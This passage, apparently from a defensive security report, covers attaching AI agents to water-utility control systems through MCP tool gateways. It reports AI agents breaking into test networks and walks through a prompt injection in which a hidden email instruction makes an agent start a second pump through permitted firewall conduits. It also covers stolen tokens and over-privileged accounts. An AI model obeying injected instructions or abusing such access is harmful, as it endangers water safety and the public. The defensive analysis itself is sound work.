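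The claim that agents use only known techniques has also weakened. Booz Allen's *Velocity* (2026) cites a Google report on attackers who exploited a previously unknown flaw in a popular system administration tool. Google believes they developed the exploit with AI, partly because the code contained an invented severity score. This is one of the first such cases seen in real attacks, and the flaw was in ordinary IT software.

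In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published stronger evidence from tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built without deliberately planting a route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the research part of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI says the successful models devised techniques it had not seen on its earlier test networks.

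| Case | Target | Techniques | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booz Allen | Laboratory plant | Mostly known | Just over 16 minutes from the perimeter to the control zone, in one run |
| Monterrey | Real water utility | Known | Hours to single out the industrial platform, then no entry |
| AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Simulated business network | Some new | 15.4 hours (median) |
| AISI, GPT-6 Astra | Simulated business network | Some new | 42.6 hours (median) |

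The fastest result came from known techniques, and the runs that required new ones took most of a day or longer. A well-hardened network may therefore give defenders who are monitoring it hours to notice an agent. The test can't show whether they would notice, because the network had automated protection but no security staff. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections, and a router error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that a model could evade a capable security team.

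The time advantage may also shrink. GPT-6.2 Astra took a little over a third as long as GPT-6 Astra, at a median cost of $168 compared with $429. Neither model attacked industrial equipment in this test. However, once an agent has broken through to an older PLC, it can command the PLC with existing techniques.

Attack plans written in tests are weaker evidence of this danger than real attacks. The security company Frenos asked ten models for plans to attack water and power systems, and three commercial models produced plans that it judged viable in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. The best open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, managed 36.2%. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* also reports that some plans left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have. Real attacks fail at those points, as Claude's did at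 the vNode login page. If the gap between commercial and open-weight models is real, providers have some power to stop attackers by closing their accounts, though the Monterrey intruder was able to use two providers' models during the campaign.

Defenders can also exploit agents' tendency to fall for decoys. Snehal Antani, who heads the security company Horizon3, told Kantrowitz in *Why AI Hackers Still Fall for Simple Traps* that AI attackers went for planted decoys 92% of the time, compared with 37% for human experts. In 90% of cases, the model's output noted that the item looked like a trap. Horizon3 sponsored the interview, so these figures warrant caution, as does Booz Allen's claim, reported in ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen*, that its own methods reduced autonomous attackers' success by more than 95%. Attackers can also instruct or train their agents to be more suspicious once decoys become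 common.

Decoys suit a control network because its traffic is regular and no operator has a reason to contact a PLC that controls nothing. A false "Station C" on the pumping network would cost little, and any attempt to log in to it would be a strong sign of an intruder. An alert that automatically closes the connection to the business network can stop an agent that has not yet reached a real pump, while one that waits for an analyst gains the plant only a few minutes.

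Some attacks will still succeed, and Booz Allen advises plants to keep tested backups of control logic, settings and operator screens, and to practise restoring them. The SCADA server's accounts must not have access to the backups, or an agent that takes over the server could alter them too.

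## What network segmentation assumes, and where to place the agent

Segmentation divides a plant's network into parts and controls the traffic between them. A company's own agent has permission to cross the boundaries that an intruder's agent would have to break through. Segmentation works only if the designers' assumptions about traffic between the parts hold. An agent breaks several of these assumptions, and the consequences depend on where in the network it runs.

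### Zones, conduits and the industrial DMZ

IEC 62443, a series of international standards for securing industrial control systems, divides a plant into zones and conduits. A zone is a group of assets with common security requirements, and a conduit is a controlled communication path between zones. Zones need not follow the Purdue levels. NIST suggests grouping devices by who manages them, how much the owner trusts them, how critical they are, where their data goes, or where they are located.

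The two pumping stations could have five zones: the business network, the industrial DMZ, the control centre (with the SCADA server, the original historian and the SCADA tool server) and one zone for each station. Separate zones for the stations are useful because NIST points out that firewalls between zones don't stop movement within a zone. NIST also warns of remote sites where little more than a padlock protects the network equipment. If the stations shared a zone, anyone who cut the padlock at Station A could send commands directly to Station B's PLC.

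Four kinds of conduit connect these zones:

| Conduit | What it carries | Side that opens the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Business network and DMZ | Tool calls to the gateway, and office staff's queries to the historian copy | Business network |
| Control centre and DMZ, for data | Measurements for the historian copy | Control centre |
| DMZ and control centre, for tools | Calls to the SCADA tool server | DMZ |
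| Control centre and each station | Polls, setpoints and pump commands | Control centre |

A firewall on each conduit lists which computers may connect to which others, and over which service, and blocks everything else. According to NIST, plants differ widely in how they treat traffic leaving the control network, and NIST advises them to make the rules for outgoing traffic as strict as those for incoming traffic.

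A data diode could replace the firewall on the historian's conduit. Its hardware passes data in only one direction, so a careless administrator or an intruder with the password can't reverse the flow as they could with a firewall. The drawback is that the copy can't acknowledge data or request missing values. If the historian stores only changes, an old timestamp on Tank B's level may mean either a steady level or a broken transfer. The plant can tell the two apart by also sending a counter of the minutes since midnight. If the copy still shows 1,320 at 22:30, the transfer stopped at 22:00.

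The diode's position also matters. In an example from NIST, a diode between Levels 2 and 3 protects everything at Level 2 and below from problems at higher levels. At the pumping stations, it would also disable the SCADA tool server, which sits at Level 3 and writes to the SCADA server at Level 2. A plant with that diode therefore can't use an agent to start pumps.

### Clients that behave unpredictably

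A firewall rule specifies computers and services, but the person who approves it usually expects them to behave in a particular way. This is reasonable in OT because most traffic is, in NIST's words, "repeatable, predictable, and designed". The program that copies the historian sends the same tags on the same schedule, and a SCADA server might poll each PLC every 60 seconds.

An agent's client might make one history query on Monday, then 200 queries and a pump start on Tuesday. The same firewall rule would allow both days' traffic. If the connection is encrypted, a monitor at the firewall can't read the calls, so the plant has to record them at the gateway.

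CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) describes two ways to detect unusual behaviour. Baseline-based detection learns what is normal and flags departures from it. The learning period has to include every mode of operation, but an agent that gets new questions every day may never stop showing new ones. Specification-based detection uses a definition of valid behaviour, such as "Pump A and Pump B never run together". That rule applies however much the agent's behaviour varies, but it triggers an alert only after the second pump has started.

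Monitoring closer to the equipment doesn't help identify the agent, because its commands look the same there as an operator's. Intruders use a plant's own software and protocols to make their activity look like an operator's too, a technique known as "living off the land".

### Office content and control commands in one program

Companies typically allow email and web access on the business network and forbid both on the control network. A hostile email can then reach an office computer, but no program can both read email and command a pump, so the email can affect the pump only through a person.

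Now suppose the engineer's host application has an email tool as well as the SCADA tools that the gateway offers:

1. An outsider emails the engineer a message with a hidden instruction to start Pump B. The mail server accepts it like any other message.
2. The engineer asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and the host fetches the message. Both computers are on the business network.
3. The model follows the hidden instruction and proposes a call to "start pump". The host sends the call to the gateway in the DMZ, over a permitted conduit.
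4. The gateway forwards the call to the SCADA tool server in the control centre, over another permitted conduit.
5. The tool server writes the new value, and the SCADA server sends the command to Station B's PLC.

If Pump A is already running, the pressure in the shared main falls. Every connection followed the firewall's rules, so its logs contain no violation. The WinCC demonstration followed the same pattern on a mock-up.

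NIST's rule against direct connections from Level 4 to the lower levels doesn't prevent this, because the command passes only between adjacent levels. Such relays were much less dangerous when each program along the way did one fixed thing with its input. A mail program, for example, displays a message and leaves the decision to the reader. The agent turns text from one zone into a command for another, so anyone who can email the engineer has a possible route to the pump.

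Adding tools multiplies these routes. A host with three tools that read outside text (email, web pages and a supplier's portal) and two that act on the plant has six combinations of source and action. A fourth reading tool adds two more. An auditor who checked only the firewall rules would miss them all because they exist inside the host.

The engineer could instead use a separate host for the SCADA tools, on a machine without email or web access. For remote access to a plant, CISA strongly recommends a jump host, a hardened computer in the DMZ that is the only way in and requires a second login factor. The separation fails if the engineer pastes text from an email into the SCADA host, but the outsider then needs the engineer's help.

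A tool server in the wrong place can also connect two zones. ISAGCA's *7 Practical Steps to Secure Multi-AI Deployments for IoT and ICS/SCADA*, a guest article for an industrial security alliance, advises companies to keep MCP servers off unprotected operator workstations so that attacks can't spread from the business network into the plant. The article cites no such incident, but one could happen at the pumping stations, where an operator's workstation already has a session with the SCADA server. If an engineer installs a tool server there and lets the office network reach it, an agent gets the operator's access and bypasses the gateway.

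### Data paths that carry commands

Engineers tend to regard a conduit for measurements as safer than one for commands, which is true when the receiving program only stores or displays the data. But a historian may also send out tag descriptions and alarm comments, and an agent may treat text in them as an instruction and send a command back to the plant through another conduit. A data diode on the outgoing conduit would let the text through, because it travels in the permitted direction.

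A command can also come from outside the plant over a connection opened from inside. Suppose the company moves the host into the control centre but keeps using a model at an outside provider, and the firewall blocks every incoming connection. The host opens an outgoing connection and sends the conversation to the provider, and the reply contains the model's proposed call, "start pump" at Station B. This is a good reason to follow NIST's advice on strict rules for outgoing traffic, since an administrator would then at least have to approve this connection.

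### Time and specialist skill

IEC 62443 defines four security levels for zones. Levels 2 to 4 describe attackers with increasing resources, skill and motivation. Only attackers at levels 3 and 4 have skills specific to industrial control systems. An owner who chooses level 2 for a pumping station accepts that an attacker with those skills might get in, and expects few to try.

An intruder's agent can supply some of the skill the intruder lacks, and it can work fast. Booz Allen's run took just over 16 minutes. Prompt injection through the company's agent requires even less skill. The attacker doesn't need to understand the PLC's protocol, because the tool server handles it, and the model can find the right pump in the tool's description. Once the engineer asks for the summary, the five steps from email to pump could take less than a minute, while the security team in the earlier example needed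 35 minutes to respond.

Segmentation still obstructs an intruder who has no valid access to the tools. Each boundary takes time to cross, and each failed attempt may raise an alert. But adding boundaries doesn't stop the outsider who sends the email, because the agent's call is allowed through all of them. A second firewall with matching rules would add cost without protecting against that attack.

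### The December 2025 guidance on AI in OT

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies published joint guidance on adding AI to OT. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it with the US National Security Agency and FBI and the cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance covers machine learning, language models and agents, and following it is voluntary. BP and five technology and security companies, including Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, contributed.

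It has four principles:

- Understand AI, including its particular risks in OT, and train staff to check its output and to work without it.
- Consider whether AI suits the task, compared with established tools, and manage the risks from data and vendors.
- Establish governance, with clear responsibilities, and test each system outside production first.
- Build in oversight and failsafes, so that people can detect a failure and return to ordinary automation or manual control.

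In its announcement, NSA (2025) put the second principle more bluntly: owners should integrate AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

CISA and its partners prefer two arrangements that give the AI system no standing access into the plant. The plant can push data out to the AI system, or a broker (an intermediary program) can pass on the data or summaries the system needs. For data bound for the business network, they recommend one-way transfer and an audited staging area, where the company can check what leaves. Any new connection should go through the plant's existing DMZ or jump host.

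The historian copy at the pumping stations fits this advice well, but the conduit from the DMZ to the SCADA tool server doesn't, because it gives the agent a permanent way in. The guidance advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, though it doesn't forbid such control. It warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. A person therefore has to approve starting a second pump on the shared main before the command goes out.

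The guidance is firmest about safety decisions, saying that language models "almost certainly" should not be used to make them. It defines safety as physical safety, which clearly includes trip limits and bypasses. Other cases are less obvious. Starting one pump is routine, but running two together causes a loss of pressure that could contaminate the water. Whether both may run is therefore a safety decision that fixed logic or a person should make, even if an agent may request either one alone.

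The pumping stations also fall short on logging. The agencies want logs to identify the AI separately from people and other machines, but the SCADA server logs it under a shared service account.

The agencies base this advice on their judgement and cite no tests of these network designs. They acknowledge that current international standards for AI mostly address ordinary IT. NIST published its OT guide in September 2023, before MCP existed. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) opened a revision of the guide in January, and according to ExecutiveGov, the proposed additions include guidance on AI, zero trust and cloud services.

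### Zero trust in OT

Under zero trust, a request earns no trust from its position in the network. The system checks identity, context and risk, and its designers assume that an intruder is already inside. In April 2026 CISA published its guide to applying zero trust in OT, together with the FBI and the US Departments of War, Energy and State. The guide is mainly for US government organisations, but any plant can use it.

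The guide ranks segmentation among the most effective protections in OT but calls it "not foolproof". Somebody may bridge an air gap, misconfigure a virtual network or write an access rule that is too permissive. These are implementation mistakes, but an agent with tools on both sides of a network boundary can defeat segmentation even when it works as intended. The guide has no section on AI, but much of its advice applies to agents.

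CISA tells plants not to connect the login systems of the business and control networks directly, and to avoid trust relationships between them. The pumping stations break this rule because the gateway uses the company's ordinary login system. An intruder who takes over the engineer's office account may therefore be able to start a pump. The plant could require a separate OT login with a second factor before the gateway offers any write tools.

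The guide also recommends granting powerful access only when someone needs it and for a limited time. The plant could give the agent write access only from 09:00 to 11:00 on a maintenance day. An email that the agent summarises at 15:00 then couldn't make it start a pump. A hostile work order might still succeed, because it can stay in the maintenance file until the agent reads it during those two hours.

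Older equipment limits how far a plant can apply zero trust. NIST notes that some PLCs and operator screens can't support it, and suggests applying it at Levels 3 to 5 and in the DMZ. At the pumping stations, the plant could check each request as far as the SCADA tool server, but not at Station B's PLC. CISA recommends protecting such devices with external controls, and mentions read and write permissions for individual tags, which a tool gateway can also apply.

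Operators must also keep a way to act in an emergency. CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and suggests special accounts that bypass the usual checks but are short-lived and strictly audited. An agent should never hold one of these accounts, because it could use it in response to an instruction that describes an urgent danger.

According to the guide, each zone should be able to run without outside networks, and security teams should agree with operators on which functions can continue in isolation and for how long. The pumping stations only partly meet this standard. If the security team disconnects both stations during an attack, each PLC can still keep its own tank full, but the control centre can no longer protect the shared main by stopping the pumps from running at the same time. The hard-wired low-pressure switches suggested earlier would then be the only automatic protection.

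### Three places for the agent

A company can reduce these problems by choosing carefully where the agent runs. The table compares three placements in the case where an attacker or a false reading has misled the agent.

| Placement | Route from agent to pump | What the misled agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Business network, reading a one-way copy of the historian | Only through a person | Give wrong advice, send plant data outside, overload the copy |
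| Business network, using a broker in the DMZ | Through the broker | The same, plus send any command that the broker accepts |
| Control network, with a local model | Through its tools, or directly if it can run programs | Give wrong advice, overload the original historian, send any command within its reach |

The one-way copy suits companies that want answers about the past, such as why a tank ran high overnight. The main inconvenience is that the agent can't fetch a tag missing from the copy, so somebody in the plant has to add it to the transfer. Disclosure remains a serious risk because the agent has plant data and may also have email and web tools.

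With a broker in the DMZ, the agent and the plant never connect directly. The broker receives each request and makes its own request to the other side. CISA and its partners have in mind brokers that pass data outward. If a tool gateway also passes commands inward, a misled agent can use it to start Pump B at the wrong moment unless the gateway's rules prevent it. An intruder who takes over the broker could also use its connections into the plant.

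The plant can reduce that last danger by reversing the connection. The broker puts requests in a queue, and a program in the control centre collects them every minute. No computer in the DMZ can then open a connection into the plant, and operators can stop the collection at any time. This makes it harder for an intruder to break into the control centre's computers, but it doesn't help against a misled agent, because the program still collects the harmful request. An operator should therefore approve each request at the SCADA screen, where Pump A's status is visible. Mike Carr of Xona Systems similarly told Food Engineering that plants should isolate AI tools from direct access to production equipment and have a person approve the changes the tools recommend.

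A local model keeps plant data away from outside providers and lets the agent keep working when the plant disconnects from the business network. Roy Kok of Mitsubishi Electric Iconics Digital Solutions, which makes SCADA software, told Food Engineering that he expects AI to reach plants in two forms, one of which is language models contained entirely on site. Such a model would work through the SCADA software's interfaces for other programs.

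An agent inside the control network reads less text from outsiders, but it still reads some. Manuals, work orders and tag lists have to be brought in, often on USB sticks, and CISA calls removable media a significant route of attack on isolated networks. The agent is also closer to the equipment. If it has a command line and shares a zone with the SCADA server, it may be able to send messages to both PLCs without using any approved tool. The company can prevent this by giving the agent and its model their own zone, with a single conduit to a tool gateway.

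For a company that needs an agent only to answer questions, the one-way copy is the best choice, because the other placements add risk and little that the company would use. A company that wants an agent to operate equipment has a harder decision. A local model in its own zone keeps email and web pages away from the agent, but the company has to buy the hardware, bring in updates safely and maintain the model. A broker is easier to run with a commercial model, and is a reasonable choice if the host has no email or web tools and an operator approves each command.

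### What a true one-way copy rules out

A one-way copy of the plant's data keeps the agent from controlling equipment directly. To move water, something has to send a signal to a PLC or a motor, or a person has to operate the equipment by hand. If the only link between the plant and the agent's network can physically carry data in just one direction, out of the plant, the agent cannot send signals to the plant. However capable it is and whatever instructions it follows, it can then contribute to physical harm only by influencing people, mainly through wrong advice.

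The argument holds only if the agent has no other path into the plant, and plants often have several. Suppose an office program works out the cheapest hours for pumping and sends a schedule to the control centre every evening. If the agent can edit the schedule, it can decide when Pump B starts, and the data diode on the historian's conduit does not prevent this. A vendor's remote maintenance link could also provide a path if the agent could reach it. The company therefore has to list everything that enters the plant from outside, including files, before it can call the copy one-way.

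People can carry an agent's programs into a segmented network, as well as its recommendations. If an agent recommends "start Pump B", an operator can check Pump A's status in a few seconds. If it writes a 200-line program for Station B's PLC and an engineer brings it in on a USB stick, the agent's work reaches the controller almost as directly as it would over a cable. The engineer may not notice a line that removes the instruction to stop at the target level.

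The December 2025 guidance suggests putting recommendations through the plant's existing change process. In a typical process, as CISA describes it, engineers check that the change will work, others review its effects on safety and operations, and a manager authorises it. Staff back up the whole system immediately before and after the change. This process is appropriate for new control logic but far too slow for every pump start. For ordinary advice, a second measurement is a more practical check.

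Wrong advice is much less dangerous than a direct command because a person has time to question it, although staff who have come to trust the agent may not. Leaked plant data could also help an intruder in a separate attack.

### Deny-by-default zones and embedded AI

Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation (ISA), is more confident about segmentation. He told Food Engineering that a plant that follows the ISA/IEC 62443 standards "should have little risk from embedded AI", meaning AI built into industrial products. He reasons that zones and conduits permit only the communication that the owner explicitly allows, so embedded AI can't communicate outside its zone unless the owner lets it.

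CISA and its partners note that some OT devices now come with AI functions that may need an internet connection. A deny-by-default firewall handles this common problem well. Suppose an update adds an assistant to the pumping stations' SCADA server, and the assistant tries to send tank levels to its maker. The firewall blocks the attempt, even if nobody at the plant knew about the new function. It also stops an operator from pasting a trend into a public chatbot on a control-room computer, though not from photographing the screen with a phone.

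The argument doesn't cover what embedded AI does inside its zone. Kok described assistants that could use a SCADA product's interfaces to build applications from a user's prompts, and systems that might detect new equipment and configure themselves. If an assistant on the SCADA server changes Station B's setpoint, nothing crosses the control centre's outer boundary, and the command reaches the station over a conduit that already permits setpoint commands. The rest of IEC 62443 offers some protection, such as limits on what each account may do, but the owner has to apply those limits to the assistant as well.

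Segmentation also does not cover an agent that the owner has deliberately allowed through. In the email attack, the conduits from the business network to the pump were all on the permitted list. The same problem arises if the assistant on the SCADA server needs its maker's cloud service to work and the company opens a connection for it. CISA and its partners recommend first asking the vendor whether the function can run on site and whether the plant can switch it off. If the company does open the connection, it has to decide what may pass through, because the firewall will no longer block the assistant by default.

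## How a gateway decides which tools and tags an agent can reach

Once the firewall lets an agent's traffic through, the tool gateway decides what the agent can do. It makes this decision both when it sends the agent a list of tools and each time the agent calls one. The decision depends on the user, the agent, the tool, the tag and the account that the tool server uses. If the rules for any one of these forbid the call, it does not go through.

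### A session from login to command

Suppose an operator opens the host application at the start of a shift. The latest MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026, describes the login in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). It builds on OAuth 2.1, a draft standard for giving a program limited access on a person's behalf without giving it the person's password. At the two pumping stations, the session would run like this:

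1. The host's client sends the gateway a request without a token. The gateway refuses it and points the client to the company's login system.
2. The client opens the login page in a browser. The operator logs in and approves the permissions that the client asks for, which MCP calls scopes.
3. The login system issues an access token that is valid only at the gateway.
4. The client asks the gateway for its tools. It attaches the token to this request and to every later one.
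5. The gateway returns the tools that this operator may use through this agent.
6. The model chooses "start pump" for Station B, and the client sends the call. The gateway checks the token again and compares the tool and the tag with its rules.
7. The gateway forwards the call to the SCADA tool server under a different credential.

MCP makes this login optional. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) does require every server to have "proper access controls", but leaves their design to the developer. A plant can also mix open and protected tools on one server, as Model Context Protocol's authorization material describes. Since even a tag list is sensitive, a plant's gateway should require a token for every call.

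Under the specification, a tool server that runs on the engineer's own computer should take its credentials from the computer's settings instead of using OAuth. Any other program that can read those settings may then get the same access.

### What filtering the tool list achieves

To build the list in step 5, the gateway collects the tools from all its tool servers. Two servers may each offer a tool called "search", so the gateway adds a prefix to tell them apart. It then removes every tool that the operator's agent is not allowed to use.

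A filtered list prevents some mistakes because it shows the model only the tools it may call. If the agents in Joo and Kim's test had been given a single tool for the permitted setpoint, they would not have had to find that setpoint by trial and error.

Hiding a tool does not block calls to it. An intruder with a stolen token can call "start pump" by name without asking for the list of tools. The list can also be out of date, since the client may keep a copy for as long as the gateway suggests, which is five minutes in the specification's example. If the company withdraws an operator's rights at 09:00, the host may still show "start pump" at 09:04. The gateway therefore has to check permissions on every call, regardless of any list it sent earlier.

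The same example marks its list as "public", which lets a shared cache store it and give it to other users. This is harmless for the example's weather tool, but a gateway that filters by user has to mark its lists as "private", or an analyst could receive the operator's list.

Under the current specification, the tool list may vary with the caller's token but not with earlier requests on the same connection. After an agent fetches an untrusted work order, the gateway therefore can't respond by removing "start pump" from the list. It can still refuse a call to that tool, or the host can switch to a token without write permission before opening the work order.

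### From tools to tags

A list of allowed tools limits which tags an agent can reach only if the tools are narrow. A "start pump" tool can write to two tags, the pump commands at Stations A and B. A general "write tag" tool takes the tag's name as an argument, so allowing that one tool could give the agent access to every writable tag in the plant. The gateway then also needs a list of allowed tags and has to check each call's arguments against it.

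Narrow tools take longer to build, and each new task may need another one. A general tool with a tag list is quicker to extend but easier to misconfigure. If an administrator permits every tag whose name begins with "Station B", the agent can reach the pump command, the alarm limit, and any tag with that prefix that an engineer adds later. A list of exact names avoids this, but somebody has to maintain it.

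The Model Context Protocol announcement of the July 2026 specification says that gateways can authorize calls from the message headers alone. By default, those headers name the tool but not the equipment it would act on, such as a pump. A tool server can partly fix this by marking an argument, such as the station, so that the client copies its value into a header. This works for text, whole numbers and yes/no values, but not for decimals, so a target level of 7.5 m would have to be sent as 750 cm. The gateway should still read the message body, because an intruder's software could put Station A in the header and Station B in the body.

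Requests for the results of earlier work need the same permission check. A slow historian query might return a reference number, or handle, that the agent uses to collect the results later. Suppose a contractor may read only Station A's tags but obtains the handle of an engineer's query about Station B. If the tool server accepts the handle as proof of permission, the contractor gets the data. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises servers to tie each handle to the user who created it.

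### The intersection rule

Each thing an agent might do is a pair of a tag and an action, such as writing to Pump B's command tag. Let *U* be the set of pairs that the user may perform, and *A* the set that the company allows this agent. *T* is what the tool can do, *G* what the tags accept, and *S* what the service account may do. The agent's effective access *E* is the intersection of all five:

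*E* = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T* ∩ *G* ∩ *S*

An administrator who wants to grant an action has to permit it in all five places, but can block it in any one.

Suppose each of the two stations has five tags: tank level, pump status, pump command, target level and alarm limit. The SCADA server rejects writes to the level and the status because they are measurements, which leaves six writable tags, three per station. An analyst may read all ten tags and write to none. An operator may start and stop pumps and change target levels. The company lets the operator's agent command the pumps, but only the operator may change target levels, at the SCADA screen. The SCADA tool server's account can read every tag and write only to the two pump commands.

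| Request | User | Agent | Tool | Tag | Service account | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's agent reads Tank B's level | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Analyst's agent starts Pump B | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Operator's agent starts Pump B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Operator's agent changes Station B's target level | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

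"Allowed" means only that this agent may start Pump B in general. Deciding whether it may do so while Pump A is running requires checking the individual call, which the next section covers.

The rule also assumes that some component enforces each set. The gateway enforces the permissions of the user and the agent, the tool server limits what the tool does, and the SCADA server enforces the limits on tags and accounts. If the gateway never looks up which user is calling, *U* has no effect, and only the other four sets limit the analyst's agent.

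### One account with full write rights

Suppose the company wants to save effort and gives the SCADA tool server one account that can write to all six writable tags. The analyst's "read tag" tool and the operator's "start pump" tool both use it. Other checks still refuse both forbidden requests, so the results in the table stay the same and a test of the finished system would show nothing wrong.

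The difference appears when those checks fail. An administrator might put an analyst in the operators' group by mistake, or an intruder might take over the tool server. In the intruder's case, only the limits on the tags and the account remain:

| Rights of the account | Tags an intruder on the tool server could write |
|---|---|
| Full write rights | Six: both pump commands, both target levels and both alarm limits |
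| Pump commands only | Two |
| Read-only | None |

Two tags are enough for an intruder to run both pumps and drain the pressure from the shared main. With all six, the intruder could also raise the alarm limits and delay the operators' warning. The company can't give "start pump" a read-only account, but it can put "read tag" on a separate tool server with a read-only account. An intruder who took over that server could not use its account to write.

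The Agentic AI Foundation similarly advises that the credentials of tool servers in general should give access only to what their tools need, with separate paths for reading and writing. It cites a system at GitHub, the software development platform, that runs its tool server read-only and sends changes through a separate job with its own permissions. A gateway in that system controls which tools an agent can see.

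A tool server with full write rights can become a "confused deputy", a program that uses its own authority on behalf of a caller who lacks it. For example, if a SCADA tool server has permission to start a pump and acts on every call it receives, an analyst without that permission can start the pump through it. To prevent this, either the tool server must be able to identify who is behind each call, or the gateway must refuse every unauthorized call before it reaches the tool server.

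### Why the gateway must not pass on the user's token

MCP forbids a gateway from forwarding the operator's token to the tool server, although that would be the most direct way to identify the caller. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a server that calls another system must use a separate token for that system. Each server must also reject any token that the login system issued for a different server.

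If the SCADA tool server accepted tokens meant for the gateway, an intruder who stole the operator's token could send it straight to the tool server, if the network allowed the connection, and bypass the gateway's rules. The logs would also become less reliable, because the tool server could record the operator's host as the sender of a request that came from the gateway. If the company's other services accepted the token too, an intruder who took over one of them could use it to access the others.

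These checks on a token's destination don't stop an intruder who uses a stolen token at the gateway, where it is valid. The MCP specification therefore recommends short-lived tokens. If tokens expire after ten minutes, one stolen from an old log file would probably be useless, but one stolen from a running host would still work.

The gateway has several ways to identify itself to the tool server:

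| Credential | What the tool server learns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One shared service account | The call came from the gateway | The tool server can't check the user's rights |
| One account for each role | An analyst or an operator is calling | It doesn't identify the person |
| A new token for each user | Which operator is calling, and through which agent | The login system and the tool server both have to support it |

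The new token differs from the forwarded one because the login system issues it for the SCADA tool server, at the gateway's request. A new token is the best choice where the products support it. Many plants will find an account for each role more practical, especially if the SCADA server has no accounts for individual staff. With separate accounts for reading and operating, the SCADA server can at least refuse an analyst's pump command by itself.

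The plant can still recover the operator's name afterwards if the gateway's log and the tool server's log share a trace identifier. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) documents a standard place for this identifier in each request. The gateway can record it next to the operator's name and pass it on, and the tool server can record it next to the pump command.

### The confused deputy in the login

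MCP's own documents mostly use "confused deputy" for a narrower attack, on the login of an outside service. At the pumping stations, this could matter if the gateway also connected to a pump manufacturer's cloud service. The attack requires four conditions:

- The gateway uses one fixed identity at the manufacturer's login system for all its users.
- It lets any client register itself.
- The manufacturer's login system remembers in the user's browser that the user has already given consent.
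- The gateway doesn't ask for consent again when a new client appears.

An attacker can then register a client and persuade an operator to click a link. Because the operator has already consented to the gateway, the manufacturer's login system skips the consent screen, and the attacker's client receives access in the operator's name.

MCP requires gateways of this kind to show their own consent page for each new client, with the client's name and the permissions it requests. A plant knows which few host applications its staff use, so it can take the simpler option of registering those in advance and accepting no others. The July 2026 specification deprecates the older method that lets clients register themselves but keeps it for compatibility, so a plant may have to switch it off.

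### Permissions that grow during a session

MCP's security guidance recommends that a client start with a few low-risk permissions and ask for more when it needs them. The operator's agent might begin with permission to read history. When it first tries to start a pump, the gateway refuses and names the missing scope. The client then requests a new token that includes that scope, and the operator may have to approve the request.

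This keeps write permission out of sessions that never need it. But the specification advises clients to include their earlier scopes whenever they request a new one, so permissions accumulate. An agent that started one pump at noon may still be able to start pumps at 15:00, even if the operator is then asking it only to summarise work orders. The host should drop the write permission after the task by going back to a token with fewer scopes.

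A scope can also cover more than the operator intended. Suppose the operator approves a "command pumps" scope because the agent needs to start Pump A. Unless the gateway has another rule, the agent can also start Pump B. MCP lets a server work out the required scope from a call's arguments, so the gateway could require a separate scope for each station. The gateway also has to apply its own rules, because MCP's guidance lists relying only on a token's scopes as a common mistake.

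The gateway should also advertise as few scopes as possible. If its first refusal doesn't name a scope, the client will normally request every scope on the gateway's published list. An operator who wants last night's tank level might then see permission to change alarm limits listed on the login page too, and approve everything out of habit.

### Products for Ignition and PI

Inductive Automation, which makes the SCADA product Ignition, announced an MCP module in September 2025. The module was then a proof of concept, with a release planned for 2026 (Inductive Automation, 2025). The company later offered a test version (Inductive Automation, *MCP Module Early Access*). Outside developers have also published tool servers for Ignition, including Socket's *ignition-mcp* and Nodeblue's *ignition-mcp-server*.

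Pkg Stats' *indyiq-pi-mcp* describes a third-party tool server for PI, a historian that AVEVA sells. AVEVA presented its own plans at its Milan conference in May 2026. Afshari (2026) showed a PI MCP Server in *Roadmap insights for AVEVA PI System and AVEVA PI Data Infrastructure*, and Hawkes showed ideas for other products.

| Product | Status | Tools | Limits on writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive Automation's module for Ignition | Early access, without support | None built in; users write their own | Depends on the users' scripts |
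| ignition-mcp | Community release, version 0.1.3 | 43 | Off until the user turns it on |
| Nodeblue's ignition-mcp-server | Community release | 17 | Off until the user turns it on |
| indyiq-pi-mcp | Third-party release, version 2.0.4 | 8 | No writing tools |
| AVEVA's PI MCP Server | On the roadmap | "Collection of tools" | Not specified |
| AVEVA's tool server for its Historian product | Idea | Examples include a tag search | Not specified |

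These descriptions come from the products' makers, so they are evidence of how the products are designed to work, not of how well they resist an attack. They are also little evidence of use in real plants. Socket lists 184 weekly downloads of ignition-mcp, but a downloaded copy may be used only for testing.

In an Inductive Automation survey of people who downloaded its module, about 80% planned to use agents for project development, such as writing scripts and building operator screens. Fewer planned to use them for data analysis or troubleshooting. An agent that builds screens doesn't need access to a pump, but a mistake in a screen can still mislead operators.

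### How the Ignition module grants access

Inductive Automation's module lets a plant define several MCP servers on one SCADA server. Each has a list of tools and a set of security levels that a caller must hold. The levels apply to the whole MCP server, so the pumping stations could have one server for analysts, with tools for reading data, and another for operators that also has "start pump". The sample configuration requires only the level "Authenticated", which would admit both an analyst's agent and an operator's agent.

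The tool list can contain exact names or a wildcard that exposes every tool in a project. Inductive Automation calls the wildcard useful for testing but warns that it could cause "context pollution", which means filling the model's input with irrelevant material. In a plant, the stronger reason to avoid it is that a tool an engineer writes for a quick test becomes available to agents without anyone having to approve it.

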